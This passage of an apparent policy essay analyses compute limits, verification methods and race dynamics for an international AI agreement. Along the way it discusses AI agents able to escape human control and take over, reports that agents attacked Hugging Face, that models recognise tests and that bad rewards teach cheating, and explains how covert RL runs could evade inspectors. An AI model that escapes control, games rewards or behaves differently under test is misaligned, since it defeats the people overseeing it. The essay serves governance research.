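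Heim and Koessler were right that compute has practical advantages as a filter, and the EU's advance notification system depends on those advantages. But the second step in their scheme, testing the models the filter selects, has become harder. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that letting agents use more compute during a test changed both their measured capability and how fast frontier AI seemed to be advancing. A regulator that tested an agent with too little compute could therefore clear a model that would be dangerous when users gave it more.

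Hooker's objections are strong against a law that treats 10²⁶ FLOP as the point where danger begins, but they don't give negotiators a better way to decide whether a training run may start.

### False positives and false negatives

A compute limit can cover a harmless model (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative). Under present laws, a false positive requires a developer to do some testing and paperwork, while a false negative leaves the public less informed than it should be. Both errors are tolerable, and the EU's procedure for contesting a classification can correct some of the false positives.

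A prohibition that wrongly covers a safe system could deprive the world of valuable medical or scientific work, while one that misses a dangerous agent could let it escape human control. Legislators didn't choose the compute thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ with those stakes in mind, so a treaty shouldn't adopt either number merely because it is already law.

Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that better research on which agents would try to escape could reduce the number of harmless systems a ban covers. But he was not optimistic about ever drawing a very tight boundary, and he thought waiting for one was too risky. How many false positives to accept depends on how much harm comes from banning a harmless system compared with allowing a dangerous one.

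### The limit as a gamble

The danger point is the least training compute that produces an agent able to escape. Suppose it is equally likely to fall anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP on a logarithmic scale. This range is invented for illustration, and a single danger point is a simplification, because the amount also depends on the base model and on the share of compute that goes into RL.

The range contains four tenfold steps. If developers use all the compute they are allowed, each tenfold rise in the limit adds 25 percentage points to the chance of crossing the danger point. Raising the limit pays only if

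benefit of the rise > 0.25 × loss from crossing.

Suppose raising the limit tenfold brings benefits worth 10 units. The table gives the expected loss from raising it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP for different ranges and two sizes of loss.

| Range for the danger point | Added chance of crossing | Expected loss if crossing costs 1,000 | Expected loss if crossing costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ | 50% | 500 | 15 |
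| 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ | 25% | 250 | 7.5 |
| 10²⁶ to 10³⁶ | 10% | 100 | 3 |
| 10²⁸ to 10³² | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the loss is 1,000, the rise is worthwhile only in the last row, and only if it is certain that nothing below 10²⁸ FLOP is dangerous. A 1% chance that the rise crosses the danger point would add an expected loss of 10 units, cancelling the whole benefit. If the loss is 30, the rise is worthwhile in every row except the first.

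A loss of 30 can represent a small chance of a very bad outcome. Someone might value a takeover at −1,000 but think there is only a 3% chance that an agent able to escape would try, which makes the expected loss from crossing the threshold 30. With the original range, the break-even probability is 4%. Someone who puts the probability at 20% will therefore reject a rise in the limit that someone at 1% considers obviously worthwhile, so the dispute over whether training produces reward-seeking agents matters at least as much to this decision as the exact range.

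Different parties also face different losses. A company might collect 8 of the 10 units of benefit but lose at most its own value, say 20 units. Its expected loss from the rise is 5, less than its gain of 8, so it goes ahead, even though the expected loss to everyone together is 250. The company could agree with its critics about every probability and still make a choice that is terrible for the world, which is a good reason not to let individual developers set the limit.

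Raising the limit gradually doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the limit goes up tenfold, developers use the extra compute and no dangerous agent appears. The danger point must then be in one of the three remaining steps, so the next rise has a one-in-three chance of crossing it. If that rise is also safe, the chance goes up to one in two, and if the one after is safe too, the last rise is certain to cross it. Under these assumptions, a good safety record is a reason for more caution, because each safe rise makes the next one more likely to cross the danger point. Gradual increases make more sense if each one also produces warning signs or better safety methods, as advocates of pacing hope.

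The case for the lower limit weakens the longer it stays in force. If the higher limit would bring 10 units of benefit every year, keeping the lower one for 25 years would forgo 250 units, as much as the expected loss from raising it. This calculation ignores the lower value people may place on distant benefits, but a permanent ban still needs a stronger justification than a short one. A temporary limit is easiest to defend if researchers use the time to narrow the range of possible thresholds or make capable agents less likely to misbehave.

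### Revising the limit

Europe's experience suggests that governments may be slow to update a compute threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds in light of technical developments. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The threshold dated from 2023, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed it within months.

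That complaint is a reason to raise the EU threshold. If the aim is to single out the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as ordinary models get larger, as it would under Hooker's percentage rule. The Commission also says that "high-impact capabilities" do not refer to a fixed level, so a model can stop being among the most advanced without becoming any safer.

A prohibition's compute limit has to fall instead. An agent's ability to escape doesn't shrink when its competitors improve, and at the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress estimated earlier, the danger point falls by about 0.78 orders of magnitude each year. Leaving the limit unchanged therefore has the same effect as raising it. With the original range, keeping it at 10²⁶ FLOP adds a 19% chance of crossing the danger point after one year, 39% after two and 58% after three.

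The agreement could require the compute limit to fall every year unless the parties jointly decided to stop lowering it. If they deadlocked, the limit would keep falling rather than weaken, but only for the few years before it reached the level of ordinary computers.

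## Whether an agreement could be verified and kept

A compute limit restrains a government only if it expects someone to notice a breach. The United States and China would not take each other's word, so each would need a way to verify that the other is following the rules. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes checks on training runs, safety tests and the use of finished models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that whether governments sign an agreement can depend on how well such checks work.

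### What inspectors could observe

Verification would naturally start with the chips, because few companies make them and inspectors can count them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Inspectors can use existing technology to visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. A less intrusive method is to have each chip reply to signals from servers around the world, since the delay in its reply limits how far it can be from each server. Chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

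Large data centres are also visible from space. According to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, Epoch AI maps them from satellite images and estimates their size partly from their cooling equipment, though the true cooling capacity could be twice or half its estimate. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites that use less than 100 megawatts.

Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to find out, or to learn of chips that nobody declared:

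| Method | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A log of each chip's work | Existing chips may be too insecure |
| Devices that copy traffic between chips | Work that differs from what the owner declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | More activity than the declared work needs | Inspectors need trusted computers to check the declarations |
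| Whistleblower programmes | Violations of any kind | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The last three could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress on them. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but much of the equipment does not exist yet. The think tank IFP has recommended building a fully verifiable data centre, which would at least show how well the methods work together.

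Several of these methods rely on compute accounting. The owner lists everything the chips did, inspectors confirm as much of the list as they can, and the parties ask whether the unconfirmed chip-hours would be enough for a violation. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm 7.1 million of them, the remaining 100,000 could supply between 2 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² FLOP of RL, at the usual 5–20% of peak speed. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues forbids post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Even with 98.6% coverage, one fairly small data centre could therefore accumulate enough unconfirmed chip-hours for a forbidden RL run in two to six months.

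Whistleblowers are a good defence against large secret projects that violate the agreement. If each of 1,000 employees independently had a 0.1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. With ten employees it would be 1%. As AI agents take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so whistleblowers will become a weaker defence.

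### How many chips a forbidden run needs

An H100 running at about 40% of its peak speed does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second. A thousand of them do 4 × 10¹⁷, so they take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to do 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 chips the same time. The table assumes that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

| Chips | Power | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
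|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 2.9 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

These figures fit what is known about real training runs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI analyst said that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. At the speed assumed here, 200,000 chips would need almost five months to complete that run.

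The limit therefore determines what kind of inspection an agreement needs. Satellites and electricity records have a fair chance of finding a site with 100,000 chips. A thousand chips use about as much power as a large office building, so finding them would depend on chip records, informants or luck. The low limit in the MIRI draft is safer if reinforcement learning becomes dangerous at a low level of compute, but it is much harder to enforce, so the draft would have governments register groups of chips as small as 16 H100s.

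RL would take longer than the times in the table because it uses chips less efficiently. A thousand H100s would need two to eight months to do 10²⁴ FLOP of RL. Inspectors would therefore have more time to find an RL run, provided they could recognise one.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to spot

During pretraining, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange large updates to its parameters, which creates fairly distinctive network traffic. Most of the work in an RL run can look more like serving customers, because the model generates each rollout by reading a task and writing an attempt. Separate sites can generate these rollouts because the attempts don't depend on one another.

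In the small agent experiment described in the first section, generation took 89% of the RL compute, so inspectors who sorted the run's operations into "training" and "use" would have counted that 89% as "use". An AI company that serves millions of customers generates text all day, and the text generated for RL would be a small addition.

One of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart find most promising, which they took from earlier work, would restrict how much data can enter or leave a small group of chips, perhaps 128 of them. The connection would be far too slow for the updates that pretraining needs but fast enough to carry text, so it would let through reinforcement learning rollouts, which are mostly text. Scher and Thiergart focus on limiting pretraining and acknowledge that agreements may eventually have to cover post-training and use as well.

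Unlike ordinary use, RL changes the model at each step, so the chips that generate rollouts must keep receiving new versions, while a commercial service can run one version for weeks. If an agreement allowed data centres to run only registered versions, inspectors could check whether the model had changed without guessing the purpose of each conversation. A register of versions would also let them add up many small RL runs on the same model, which a limit on single runs would miss.

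*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that could support such a rule. Simple devices would copy the traffic in a data centre and give inspectors a hash of it, a short code that reveals nothing about the content but would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Inspectors would later pick records at random, and the owner would have to open them in a sealed computer that reported only whether they broke a rule. According to the paper, checking a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and use, would probably not be enough to catch covert development. If so, inspectors would have to examine much more than total FLOP to enforce a treaty that limits it.

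Random checks can be very effective. Suppose a violation requires 10,000 false records and inspectors open one record in every 1,000. They would have about a 0.005% chance of missing every false one. But inspectors can only sample data centres they know about, and some honest records will fail the test because of faulty equipment. If a large site produced 5 million records a day and one in a million failed by accident, checking all of them would raise about five false alarms a day. The parties would need an agreed procedure for investigating alarms. Without one, they might excuse cheating as a malfunction or end the treaty over a software bug.

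### The argument over secret projects

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The next day, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. The first reports left unclear whether the figure included RL, but the post links to a clarification on Twitter that it does. If leading models need so little compute, a project too small for inspectors to find might soon be able to train a dangerous one.

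Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of AI training runs, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods make training about three times as efficient, a secret project would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. However, he also lowered his estimate of the computing power behind the Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000.

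Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects are easier than people had assumed and that a pause therefore can't last as long.

Nesov is right that 10²⁶ FLOP is still a lot of compute to hide, since it would take 10,000 chips more than nine months. But that is what a model needs today. At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress estimated earlier, the same model would need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, which 1,000 chips could do in 80 days. His argument therefore supports an agreement that lasts a few years, provided inspectors can keep hidden stocks of chips down to the low thousands.

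Some estimates of hidden stocks are much higher. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario called "Plan A" in which a US–China deal delays superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising it, report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. According to a project estimate quoted in comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence if it began preparing a year before the deal. The median estimate was equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. These figures assume there are far more chips than today, and the project says its members disagreed about the modelling.

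At the speed used above, 1.5 million H100s would do 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days, so it would hardly matter whether a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A secret project on that scale would also need perhaps 2 gigawatts of power if it used H100s, and the project's figure does not allow for the chance that someone would later find it. Still, the figure is a strong argument for making a deal before the world has hundreds of millions of chips, because half a percent of a smaller total is far fewer chips.

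A new approach to AI might not need many chips. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one participant objected to writing as if restrictions on giant data centres were enough to prevent extinction. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is roughly right, limiting chips would also slow the search for better methods, but it would not stop the progress that doesn't depend on large amounts of compute.

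### When racing pays

Verification matters because each party may gain by cheating. How much it gains depends on what it thinks would happen if it won.

Suppose two countries each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a result worth 80. A country that wins the race gets 100, the loser gets 40, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 70 on average. Any race also has a probability *d* of ending in a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone. Your expected payoffs are:

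| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 80 | 40(1 − *d*) |
| You race | 100(1 − *d*) | 70(1 − *d*) |

If *d* is 5%, racing gives you 95 instead of 80 when your rival holds back, and 66.5 instead of 38 when it races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each of you does better by racing whatever the other does, but you would both get 80 instead of 66.5 if you both held back.

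If *d* is 50%, racing against a rival that holds back gives you only 50, so you hold back too. But if your rival races, you race as well, because racing gives you 35 and holding back gives you 20. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side wants to do whatever the other does. The game becomes a stag hunt once *d* passes 20%.

Below 20%, an agreement needs a real chance of catching cheats. Suppose inspectors find a secret project with probability *q*, before it can cause a catastrophe, and the penalties leave the cheat with 50. Cheating doesn't pay if

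50*q* + 100(1 − *d*)(1 − *q*) < 80.

| Chance of catastrophe, *d* | Chance of detection needed, *q* |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 15% | 14% |
| 20% or more | None |

So verification doesn't have to be perfect. If Baker and colleagues' six methods worked independently and each had only a 7% chance of exposing a project, there would be a 35% chance that at least one did, which is enough for the second row. They describe the methods as "largely" independent, but a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Lighter penalties would raise the required chance of detection. If a country that was caught could expect 70 instead of 50, deterring it at a *d* of 5% would take a 60% chance of detection.

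### Beliefs about the danger point

The danger point affects this game through *d*. Under the invented range in the previous section, raising the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP has a 25% chance of crossing the danger point. A government that is certain crossing it would cause a catastrophe would set *d* at 25%, while one that thinks an agent able to escape has only a one-in-five chance of taking over would set it at 5%.

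If one government is confident and the other is worried, the confident one races whatever its rival does. The worried one knows this, and since racing then gives it 52.5 instead of 30, it races too. A one-in-three chance of detection would stop the confident government from racing, even if its view of the danger stayed the same. Governments may not agree about the danger point for a long time, which is a strong reason to work on verification now.

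To hold back, a worried government must also trust its rival to do the same. At a *d* of 50%, holding back is the better choice if the government thinks there is more than a 33% chance that its rival will hold back too. At a *d* of 25%, that chance must be more than 82%. Between those figures, a public promise or a successful inspection could raise the government's trust enough to make holding back the better choice.

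New evidence about the danger threshold could strengthen or weaken an agreement. If scientists showed that the threshold was just above the compute used to train today's models, more governments would be in a stag hunt, where each prefers to hold back as long as the others do. If they showed that nothing below 10²⁸ FLOP was dangerous, countries would again be tempted to race to 10²⁷, and reasonably so, but they would then be closer to the threshold when they next considered an increase.

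### Racing and safety precautions

The game above treats the danger of a race as fixed, but competitors can increase it by taking fewer safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

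If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety slightly gains a better chance of winning but faces more danger if it wins. These effects balance when

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

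| Teams | Enmity | No one knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Disaster is less likely here when there are fewer teams and less hostility between them. Surprisingly, it is more likely when teams know where they stand, because a team that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know its position is more careful.

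Inspections wouldn't necessarily cause the problem in this model, where teams can't agree to stop and the information they get is about how capable their competitors are. Inspectors could report that a country was obeying the limit without revealing how good its methods were, which is also what the designers of confidential verification want. The model is an argument against systems that publish everything. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that openness would reduce the incentive to race, because competitors could quickly copy any advance. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on how long copying takes.

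### Is coordination easier than people assume?

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, has questioned whether an AI race is unavoidable since at least *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, April 2026), she argued that going fast isn't clearly good for a country or company, even on selfish grounds. In the game's terms, she thinks *d* may well be above 20%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar case.

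Five days later, Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asked what makes coordination difficult. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei run or founded leading AI companies, and all say that AI could be a huge danger. If they decided together to pause, she asks, would they really fail to win over the other people they needed, or to work out how to police the pause? She accepts that China's leader is one of those people, but sees no reason to assume he can't be persuaded.

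Her questions are useful because they make sceptics name an obstacle. Calling the competition an "arms race" doesn't name one, since the game shows that the same competition can end in cooperation if the players fear losing control enough. But she understates the problem of having many players. If five parties must all hold back and each is 90% likely to, the chance that all five do is 59%. That is more than enough if *d* is 50%, but well short of the 82% needed if *d* is 25%. A single leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would lower the figure much further.

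Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, reaches a similar but more guarded conclusion. In his example, extinction has a 50% chance if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing is then better if your rival rushes, but against a patient rival it adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which winning may not be worth. He adds that holding back can be better even against a rival that races, if a second racer adds enough danger. In the game above, if *d* is 50% with one racer and 75% with two, joining the race gives you 17.5 and staying out gives you 20.

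He warns that expecting the other side to defect can be self-fulfilling. He also accepts that some governments might race whatever anyone else does, because they care too much about winning or don't believe in the danger.

### What restraint would cost

Carlsmith supports restraint but thinks its advocates understate the drawbacks, including those of delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe unrelated to AI that would end or permanently ruin civilisation. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a year of waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by roughly 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. Waiting five years would easily be worthwhile if researchers cut the risk from 20% to 10% in that time, but a pause that started at a risk of 1% would soon stop being worthwhile.

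A regime strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would have a great deal of power that someone could abuse. This risk seems greatest in plans that put all advanced AI in one project or rely on one country's military dominance. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian states.

Letting safe projects go ahead is also difficult because the United States and China may have no neutral party to review them. A domestic developer can show its methods to a regulator that doesn't compete with it. But if Chinese inspectors evaluate an American safety case, the United States will assume that the Chinese government has learned its secrets. The MIRI draft gives inspectors from both countries access to training code, so it would face this problem from the first application. A complete ban avoids the problem, but it also gives up the benefits of approved projects and some of the research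 that the pause was meant to make time for.

One of Carlsmith's biggest uncertainties is about algorithms, which are much harder to monitor than chips. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a secret project with 10% of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. At the more recent rate of sixfold a year, it would take 1.3 and 2.6 years, though a pause would probably slow such progress. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of a pause for a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer, but he doubts it could last for decades. He also thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms everywhere would itself be frightening.

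### Nuclear, chemical and biological precedents

Nuclear inspections are the closest precedent for chip controls. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for uranium and plutonium, much as AI inspectors would account for chips, and chips, like these materials, come from large, specialised plants. Before 1991, Iraq passed inspections of its declared material while running a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War. The agency then sought wider access to undeclared sites. An AI treaty would need that access from the beginning, because counting declared chips would not reveal undeclared ones.

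Governments can also suspect violations that haven't happened. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq partly because US intelligence agencies were overconfident that Iraq still had forbidden weapons. An ambiguous power meter reading could lead to a similar mistake.

The agency also has a threshold grounded in physics. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and designs its inspections to detect the loss of that much. Nobody has such a threshold for RL compute, and it would fall as methods improved. Unlike plutonium, a trained model can be copied and taken out of a data centre as a file, so inspectors who found an illegal training run a week after it ended might be too late.

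The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide to RL. Many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary uses, so the treaty bans them according to purpose and has inspectors visit factories as well as weapons stores. RL can also serve different purposes, since training an agent to find software flaws can help with defence or attack. International inspectors confirmed in 2023 that member states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up its declared weapons, went on to use sarin and chlorine. Inspectors can at least identify a chemical from a sample, whereas tests of an AI model are much less conclusive.

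The worst precedent is the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons but set up no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and ran a huge secret programme across many facilities for years. Carlsmith compares this to research on algorithms, which can also go on in ordinary-looking laboratories. Turning the results of that research into a model would still require chips, so a compute agreement offers a second chance to detect it, which the biological convention did not.

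All three treaties also had the advantage that most governments could do without the banned weapons and companies made little money from them. General-purpose AI is profitable in almost every industry, so restraint would meet more resistance at home. On the other hand, a country that secretly builds a superintelligent agent might be its first victim, whereas it could usually control a secret nuclear bomb. Baker and colleagues think a frightening event could bring rivals together quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did.

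### If a party leaves

North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb three years later. A country that left an AI agreement could move much faster. With 100,000 chips already in place, it could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a co-author's estimate that a US–China deal would have about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6.7% a year, or 19% over three years. The author puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal at around 20% over the decade. These are informal judgements, but they suggest negotiators should worry about open withdrawal at least as much as about hidden chips.

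The same author fears that a deal which lets countries keep building data centres would let them accumulate "dry tinder", chips that could drive a much faster race if the deal collapsed. To address this, Plan A proposes putting America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Neither country could defend its chips against the rival next door, and each could destroy its own chips as it left. Carlsmith likewise suggests building approved data centres where the other side could attack them if cooperation failed.

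Neither government seems likely to agree to place its most valuable computers beside its main rival, and a false alarm might lead one of them to destroy the chips needlessly. A low cap on the number of chips would leave fewer to fight over, but it would also require countries to give up more computing power while the agreement lasted, including the chips that run ordinary, useful AI.

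## What AI companies and governments have committed to

By early December 2026, no group of companies or governments had agreed to limit training, so inspectors had no such agreement to verify. Several had publicly favoured restraint, and a few had promised specific steps. A promise is good evidence of coordination if keeping it requires a sacrifice and rivals can tell whether it has been kept.

### Promises to stop if others do

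In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, in which developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. The scheme could run on public pressure alone, a contract between developers, a shared auditor, or law. Nobody would need to know the danger point in advance, but the pause would start only after a model had been built and had failed its test, and models now often recognise when they are being tested.

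At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised governments that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether a model had crossed them.

More recent promises depend on what rivals do. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. In June Anthropic offered to slow down if all its competitors did the same, which the software blog Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept". These statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do. In the earlier game, a country that preferred to hold back as long as its rival did would make this kind of promise, but a country that intended to race could also make it without giving anything up.

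### Amodei's first essay

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked companies to slow down without waiting for everyone else. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his position had hardened because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

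Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who could check how a model was being trained as well as how the finished model performed. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

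Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing". Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* notes that both companies kept releasing models. Outsiders can see these releases, but the risk Amodei described comes mainly from the next models, which are still in training, so a release does not prove that a company is ignoring its own advice.

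Companies have made the most progress on the first step, admitting evaluators. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to do this, and Anthropic has started working with some evaluators. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says the evaluators are getting less access than employees have, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's report.

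### Five principles for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines legislation for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the five principles:

- Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
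- A government agency or licensed third party would test and audit models, and the authorities could block the training, internal use or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would get employee-like access.
- After training a much more capable model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait.
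- Models that reached certain capabilities would need matching safety and security, and the authorities could stop the training or deployment of those that lacked it.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. How much it would slow a company depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If researchers would work 25% faster with the new model than with the old one, then in 90 days without it they lose as much progress as they would make in 18 days with it. If they would work ten times as fast, they lose 81 days' worth. The rule would therefore slow companies only a little now, but much more if AI research began to accelerate rapidly.

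A 90-day wait would also let a new model help build its successor only about four times a year, but it would not limit how much more capable each successor could be. A company could use ten times as much RL in every generation and still obey the rule. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI thinks the proposed waits are too short and would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

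### What Anthropic did on its own

The second essay also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's parameters against theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied in January. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

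Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its teams for RL, pretraining and running models, and was moving more than 100 others. It also began reviewing its RL environments, the tasks and simulated settings in which its models practise. The review could matter more than the delay, given experimental evidence that broken tasks and badly chosen rewards teach models to cheat.

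Smaller research projects continued in the meantime. If methods kept improving at the sixfold yearly rate estimated earlier, the delayed run would need about 19% less compute for the same result. Anthropic would still lose time to its competitors, but the model it trained could be somewhat more capable than the one it had planned for November.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period, which starts when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but safety and security research can continue. If a model speeds up research by 25%, the wait would delay Anthropic's progress by less than three days per model.

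Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work. The essay does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of how staff used the model.

Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay, telling investors in its 26 October filing to sell shares to the public that it had put off a pretraining run for more than a month. Tech Trenches believes that something was postponed, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The filing is better evidence than a blog post, but it did not oblige Anthropic to keep waiting. An embedded evaluator with access to Anthropic's computer job logs could fairly easily check the start date and whether Anthropic followed the 14-day rule. If the evaluator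 published the findings, that would address most of this criticism.

Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with Amodei's essay, which proposes a regulator that could block training and says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. In October, Politico reported on a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Anthropic said it would revise the bill's language on state laws.

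Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the essay but said Anthropic should be judged by its actions. He suggested that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say whether it supports the bill. That would be a good, public test, whereas the training delay is almost invisible to outsiders.

### OpenAI's evolving limit

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Their reason was that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

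For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would use the pretraining loss measure that OpenAI had proposed, along with other tests, and would require developers to show that they could still monitor their models. They give no figure or date for the threshold and name no body to enforce it. They also don't specify whether "relative to people" means relative to an expert working alone or to one with AI tools. If it includes AI tools, the limit could rise every time the models improved.

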